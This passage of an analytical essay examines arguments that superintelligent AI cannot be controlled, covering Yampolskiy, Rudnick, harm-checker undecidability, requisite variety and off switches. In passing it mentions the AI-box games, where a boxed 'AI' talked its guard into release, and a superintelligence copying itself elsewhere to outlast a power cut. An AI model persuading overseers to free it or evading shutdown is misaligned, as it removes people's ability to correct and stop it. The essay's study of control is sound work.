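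In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control by starting from what people want rather than from the machine. People have control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them. Excluding foregone conclusions is sensible because wanting the sun to rise doesn't give anyone control over it. On this definition, people could keep control of their food supply without controlling every AI system involved. They could also lose control of it without any machine gaining control, for instance if unreliable software disrupted deliveries.

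Setting the goals matters as much as achieving them. If a machine kept everybody healthy and content according to its own idea of what is good for them, and nobody could persuade it to do anything else, people might get much of what they would have asked for. But they would not be in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because their choices would make no difference. The passenger at the gym is in the same position if the car ignores her request to go home.

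At the opposite extreme, Haider defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. That may well be true, but the definition sets a very high standard. By that standard, a passenger who tells a taxi driver to take her to the station doesn't have complete control of the taxi if she doesn't know which of two roads he will choose.

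Whether control would be good also depends on the kind of control. According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) pointed out that controlling oneself is usually good, whereas controlling other people, as slaveholders did, is not. If an AI were enough like a person, some forms of control over it might be wrong. Vacek (2023) replied that limited but considerable control over AI systems is desirable. Dictating everything a person does resembles slavery, but stopping someone from hurting others doesn't, so an AI might be owed freedom from the first kind of control but not the second. Nyholm's question arises only if control is possible, and answering it wouldn't tell us whether it is.

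### Making a decision and having the final say

Yampolskiy's boldest statement is that "open-ended decision making and control are not compatible by definition". He doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need these:

1. A superintelligence makes open-ended decisions, meaning that nobody has settled in advance what it will do in every situation.
2. Controlling a system means having the final say in what it does.
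3. Nobody can have the final say in an open-ended decision that something else makes.
4. So nobody can control a superintelligence.

The first premise is reasonable, because a machine that could only carry out choices people had already made would be little help in situations they hadn't foreseen. The second comes from Yampolskiy's account of control. The argument depends on the third, which he doesn't defend separately.

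The third premise is true only if having "the final say" means making each decision oneself. A newspaper editor may let a columnist choose the subject, the argument and every word. The columnist's decisions are then open-ended, but the editor can still refuse to print the column, and so has the final say in what the paper publishes. If control did mean making each decision oneself, then leaving any decision to someone else would mean not controlling it, however intelligent that person was. The argument would apply equally to a nine-year-old who decides what to draw.

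An editor who can refuse a brilliant columnist's work still has to read each column before it goes to press and understand it well enough to notice a libel. If the columnist wrote ten thousand columns a night in a language the editor barely knew, the right to refuse them would be of little use. This is a good reason to expect that people would struggle to use a veto over a superintelligence, but it doesn't make the idea of one contradictory.

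Yampolskiy thinks people in complete control of an intelligence should have more than a final say. They should also be able to give it any goals or ethical code, remove its ability to drive or remember faces, and set its IQ to between 70 and 80. A superintelligence could meet this last requirement, because its operators would only need the ability to reduce its intelligence. A machine with an IQ of 75 would not be a superintelligence, but the machine would remain one until they used that ability.

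He also offers a proof that explicit control is impossible. Suppose someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. So no system can obey every possible order.

The argument is correct, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. Even the simplest robot, or a soldier, would fail if required to obey every order. The paradox rules out one sense of control for every agent, and a rule that orders about obedience don't count would avoid it with little loss.

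Yampolskiy's more substantial point is that control and safety conflict, because people sometimes order harmful things. If the passenger tells the car to drive off a cliff, it must either do so or disobey her. However, this conflict arises only if one person is supposed to have unlimited control. Chin and colleagues note that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, the manufacturer might keep control over whether the car leaves the road and let the passenger choose where on the road it goes.

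Finally, he argues that a superintelligence can't share our values and still be useful. He says an ideal adviser would have better values than ours, and we would learn little from one whose values were the same. But an adviser can share our values and know more facts than we do. A patient and her doctor may both want only her recovery, and she still needs the doctor to tell her which drug will help.

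### The claim about all possible worlds

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, gives a more careful argument, in ten steps, that no possible world contains a superintelligence under human control. The steps reduce to five:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. If humans solve the control problem, at least one human limits what a superintelligence can do.
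3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. So if humans solve the control problem, at least one human is as intelligent as a superintelligence, which contradicts the first premise.
5. So humans can't solve the control problem in any possible world.

The argument is valid, and the first two premises follow from ordinary definitions, but the third doesn't. Rudnick defines a superintelligence in roughly the usual way, by how far it outperforms people, and that definition leaves open what could limit it.

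Rudnick concedes that less intelligent things can sometimes limit more intelligent ones. For example, the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree, then grows out of the ant's body and infects other ants. Researchers found the fungus in the ant's muscles but not in its brain, so it apparently forces the ant to act without changing what the ant wants. Rudnick therefore restricts the third premise to superintelligences, reasoning that limits may work differently above some threshold of intelligence.

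The evidence for such a threshold comes from contests. To beat the chess program AlphaZero in a fair game, a player must be at least as good at chess as it is, and Rudnick thinks of control as a similar game in which the only rules are the laws of physics. Rudnick also cites two games in which Yudkowsky played the part of an AI locked in a box, communicating with a guard only by text. Both times the guard let him out, despite standing to earn $10 by refusing.

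Even if this evidence were much stronger, it could only show what is likely to happen in our world. The third premise has to hold in every possible world, so one imaginary exception is enough to refute it. Suppose a superintelligence runs on a computer with no network connection, no robot arms and nobody to talk to, and a child pulls out the plug. The child has limited what the superintelligence can do. This story may be unlikely, and the machine would be useless, but the story is consistent.

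Rudnick considers two other exceptions. Programmers might give a machine a goal while it is no cleverer than they are, and it might keep the goal as it becomes superintelligent. Or a superintelligence might agree to a limit. Rudnick calls both "insignificant" control, because a limit is significant only if it wouldn't exist without human intervention and lasts as long as the machine does. The machine could withdraw its consent at any time, and even a goal it wanted to keep might change if a cosmic ray altered its memory.

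This condition could require only that the limit does in fact last, or it could require someone to guarantee that it will. On the first reading, some possible machine keeps its original goal until it stops working, and that machine is under significant control. Rudnick calls it "an open possibility" how long such a limit would last, but an exception only has to be possible. On the second reading, greater intelligence doesn't help. Rudnick thinks a still more intelligent machine could control a superintelligence, but even that machine couldn't guarantee in every possible world that no cosmic ray would interfere. Neither reading supports the premise that control requires equal intelligence.

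The remaining way to save the argument is to put the third premise into the definition, so that a machine counts as a superintelligence only if nothing less intelligent can limit it. Some people use the word roughly this way. Yampolskiy quotes one writer for whom superhuman intelligences are "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints" that human designers create. The conclusion is certainly true under that definition, but the definition doesn't establish whether a machine that outdoes everybody at science, planning and persuasion is a superintelligence in this sense.

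Yampolskiy relies on nearly the same premise when he says that a mechanism for controlling a superintelligence must be at least as smart as it is. People would then need a second superintelligence to control the first, a third to control the second, and so on without end. This regress doesn't start if something simple, such as a locked door or a power cut, can do some of the controlling. Whether simple controls would be enough against a machine that tried to defeat them is part of the question of who would win.

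### A perfect checker for harm

Some impossibility arguments start from mathematics instead of definitions. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no checker can examine a program and its input and always correctly determine whether running the program would harm people. Such a checker would let a guard run every harmless program and block every harmful one.

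The proof starts from a 1930s result about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each showed that no general method can do this for every program and every input. Some cases are still easy, such as a program that prints "hello" once and then stops.

For any program T, we can build a longer program that first runs T, sealed off from the outside world so that T itself can't hurt anybody. If T stops, the longer program then does something harmful, such as opening the floodgates of a dam.

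| What T does | What the longer program does | What a perfect checker must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually stops | Opens the floodgates | Harmful |
| Runs forever | Never gets to the floodgates | Harmless |

Anyone with a perfect checker could therefore find out whether T ever stops by checking whether the longer program is harmful. This would work for every T, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so there is no perfect checker.

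For example, T might test the whole numbers one after another and stop if it finds a counterexample to some conjecture. The checker would have to prove or disprove the conjecture before it could determine whether the dam was safe.

The program in this example needs only a few lines of code and almost no intelligence. No checker could be right about all such programs, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. A related result, Rice's theorem, covers more ordinary questions. For example, no method can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one password, but people still write and test login pages.

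To apply the proof to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to carry out any computation. That is a fair assumption, but people meet it too. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". A clerk with a pencil could therefore decide to work through T by hand and open the floodgates if it stopped. This means there is no perfect way to check whether he will harm anybody, but employers manage clerks without one.

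A guard doesn't need a perfect checker, because it can safely make some kinds of mistake. For example, it could refuse to run any program that contains an instruction to open the floodgates. It would then block the longer program in both rows of the table. When T runs forever, that would be a mistake, but it would only stop a harmless program from running. More generally, a cautious guard would run a program only if it had a proof that the program was safe. Such a guard never has to let a harmful program through, but it might block nearly everything useful. In the extreme case, it would block every program, which is as useless as never switching the machine on.

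Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can predict what some programs will do, and that approximate checks are possible, though they say these would at best leave an arbitrarily small but positive rate of error. They are less hopeful about formal verification, which proves that particular programs behave correctly. It works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they believe a machine able to tackle epidemics or poverty could not work within such restrictions.

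That may be right, but it is a judgement about engineering and not part of the theorem. A programming language that allows uncheckable programs also allows checkable ones. Designers don't need a method that works for every possible program, because they can choose a program they are able to check.

We don't know how hard this would be, even for very small programs. Alfonseca and colleagues (2016), in an earlier version of the paper, described the search for "busy beavers", tiny machines that write as many marks as possible before stopping. The record for five-state machines was 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, and there were about 40 others that nobody could prove would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. This particular question could be answered even though no general method exists, but answering it took decades, and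 the machines were far simpler than any modern AI system.

The theorem also assumes that people have an exact definition of harm and a checker with full information about how the world would respond to whatever the program does, but they have neither. A real checker would fail more often because nobody had specified that a certain chemical was poisonous than because of the halting problem.

People can avoid some of the difficulty by checking what a machine makes instead of the machine itself. *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (Rivelli, 2025) proposes "mediated control", in which advanced AI produces algorithms for society's critical processes instead of running those processes itself. A city might ask an AI to write a program for its traffic lights. Engineers could then prove that the program never shows green in two conflicting directions, which is much easier than proving that the AI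 would never do so. The proof would cover only the traffic lights, not anything else the AI did while writing the program.

### How many responses a controller needs

A different argument starts from the law of requisite variety, proposed by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics. Under this law, roughly, a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the different things that can go wrong. Yampolskiy lists the law among the results that count against controlling AI, and Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their four conditions for being in control. The others are the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and subsystems whose goals are close enough to those of the whole system.

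Suppose the wind can push a boat off course by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 degrees, and the helmsman can turn it back by 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. If he always picks the best response, the boat ends up either on course or 1 degree off. He can't do better, because each of his four responses exactly cancels only one of the eight disturbances, which leaves four that he can't fully correct.

The general rule is

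$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

which here is 8/4 = 2. It holds on the condition that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The same sum in bits is 3 − 2 = 1, since choosing among eight things takes three bits and choosing among four takes two.

A lack of information limits the helmsman in the same way. If he could turn the boat by any number of degrees, but his instruments didn't distinguish a wind of 0 from 1, 2 from 3, 4 from 5, or 6 from 7, he would have to respond the same way to both winds in each pair and would again end up with at least two outcomes. This is one reason Aguirre requires that people understand the system they control.

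A superintelligence could probably do vastly more things than its operators have responses for, as people who apply the law to superintelligence argue. But how many responses the operators need depends on what they are trying to achieve.

| What the helmsman will accept | Responses he needs |
|---|---|
| Exactly on course | 8 |
| No more than 1 degree off, on either side | 3 |
| No more than 3 degrees off, on either side | 2 |
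| No more than 7 degrees off | 1 (do nothing) |

With a coarser aim, he needs fewer responses to the same wind. If he doesn't mind being 1 degree off on either side, turns of 1, 4 and 7 degrees are enough. Dictating a machine's every decision is the finest aim. If the machine makes a thousand yes-or-no decisions a second, a person who presses one of two buttons each second can settle only one decision in a thousand. Someone who only wants the machine to stay in its building has a much coarser aim, because almost none of those decisions affect whether it leaves.

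An off switch can do even better, because it breaks the condition behind the law. Cutting the power to a factory stops every machine, whatever it was making, so one response turns many different situations into the same outcome. The condition would hold again if the machines could counteract the power cut. For example, if a superintelligence had already copied itself to other computers, cutting the power in one building would leave many different outcomes, depending on where the copies were. So the law doesn't rule out controlling a superintelligence, but it helps explain why control would be easier before the machine has many ways to affect the world.

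For Chin and colleagues, a controller's variety also includes how often it can act. Aguirre illustrates the problem of a slow controller with a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass for everyone else. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, finds the analogy quite persuasive and says the company would probably develop well-meaning ways to work around her, because it couldn't keep waiting for someone so slow and so often absent.

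Nobody in this story resists her, and she might even agree with most of what the company does. But she can no longer direct it in any detail, and Aguirre thinks her control would become either impossible or meaningless. She could still insist that the company stop at the end of each of its days and wait for her approval. If she worked without a break and the company paused while she decided, she would get a new request about every 29 minutes of her own time. That job would be demanding but intelligible, though it would slow the company down. Aguirre expects competition to push real developers to hand over more decisions instead. His example therefore gives reasons to expect people to lose control, one of which is that keeping it would slow them down.

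### Predicting the result without the moves

A chess beginner watching a strong engine play a club player can be almost certain that the engine will win, but she can't predict its moves. Even if she could guess each move correctly half the time, her chance of guessing 40 in a row would be about one in a trillion. Yudkowsky calls this combination of a predictable result and unpredictable steps Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer who knows its goal can be more confident of the result but less confident of the steps.

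Yampolskiy gives a short proof that a superintelligence must be unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, the person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so no person can predict its decisions.

This argument is convincing if it means that nobody can work out all of the machine's decisions unaided, but it doesn't apply to each decision separately. The beginner can predict that the engine will take a queen her friend has left undefended, if it has no better move. She could also predict every move by running a second copy of the engine with the same settings, without getting any better at chess. Yampolskiy accepts that people might predict a superintelligence better than chance. His proof also doesn't rule out predicting outcomes, since the beginner knows who will win even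 though she couldn't win herself.

If control means getting the outcomes one wants, a more intelligent machine could in one respect be easier to control than a less intelligent one. Someone who wants to beat a club player at chess can rely on a strong engine more than on a weak one, even though she understands its play less. But she can rely on it only if she knows its goal. If somebody had secretly set it to lose as fast as possible, she would wrongly expect it to win, and its skill would make it lose faster.

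She also can't learn anything about side effects from knowing the goal. Side effects hardly matter in chess, because the pieces have no interests and the game ends, but they matter a great deal in a factory. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have predicted that it would make a great many bottles, but he couldn't have inferred from this that it would bankrupt him.

Limits can make up for some of this uncertainty, depending on how people state them. A list of forbidden methods covers only those somebody has thought of, and a superintelligence might find others. A list of permitted moves rules out everything else, including methods nobody has thought of. For example, a chess engine can't move a rook diagonally, however strong it is, because the program that runs the board accepts only legal moves. People can rely on that limit without predicting the engine's moves.

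A chess engine can be confined to legal moves because it can't change the program that runs the board, and because chess players know exactly which moves are legal. There is no complete list of permitted acts for a machine that manages a hospital. If its operators wrote a short list, the machine might be safe but of little use. If the list included "send any message to any member of staff", it would permit many acts that the operators hadn't imagined.

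### Which combinations are contradictory

Some combinations of intelligence and control are logically or mathematically impossible, while others could exist but people may be unable to build or maintain them.

| Sense of "intelligence" | Sense of "control" | Are they compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent, however simple | It obeys every possible order, including "Disobey!" | No |
| An agent that makes its own decisions | Its operators make each of those decisions | No |
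| An agent that nothing less intelligent can limit | Less intelligent people limit it | No, by definition |
| An agent whose choices people can't match | A person works out all of its choices unaided | No |
| Any program that anyone could write | A checker passes every harmless one and blocks every harmful one | No |
| A system far better than people in virtually all domains | People keep it within limits | Yes, but hard if the limits must leave it useful |
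| The same | People can stop or alter it | Yes, but hard if it opposes them or acts too fast |
| The same | People set goals and reliably achieve them with its help | Yes, but hard to give it the right goals |
| Superhuman knowledge with no goals of its own | People decide what to do with its answers | Yes, if developers can keep it free of goals |

The contradictions in the first five rows come from words such as "every", "each", "all" or "nothing". They disappear if people accept an agent that obeys nearly all sensible orders, or a checker that blocks some harmless programs. This doesn't show that the weaker kinds of control are good enough. If one uncorrected mistake could kill everybody, a safeguard that is right 99.9% of the time may be inadequate, and Yampolskiy insists on complete control because of stakes like these. But anyone who argues this way is claiming that the available control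 would be too weak, and has to give reasons beyond the definitions for expecting it to fail.

Some of the compatible combinations can be achievable even if others are not. For example, people might be able to switch off a machine whose decisions they could neither understand nor direct.

Wiener's sentence about complete subservience and complete intelligence fits the second row of the table if a completely intelligent agent always acts on its own best judgement. But if intelligence is skill at planning, as Bostrom describes it, a completely intelligent agent could use that skill to carry out somebody else's decisions, like the perfect planners in the proofs about corrigible designs. The manager who told his accountant to follow her own judgement in everything, and also to do exactly as he said, made the same mistake as the person who orders a robot to disobey. He could have told her to follow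 her own judgement except where he had given an order. She could then have done what he asked, but he would still have had to work out when an order was needed.
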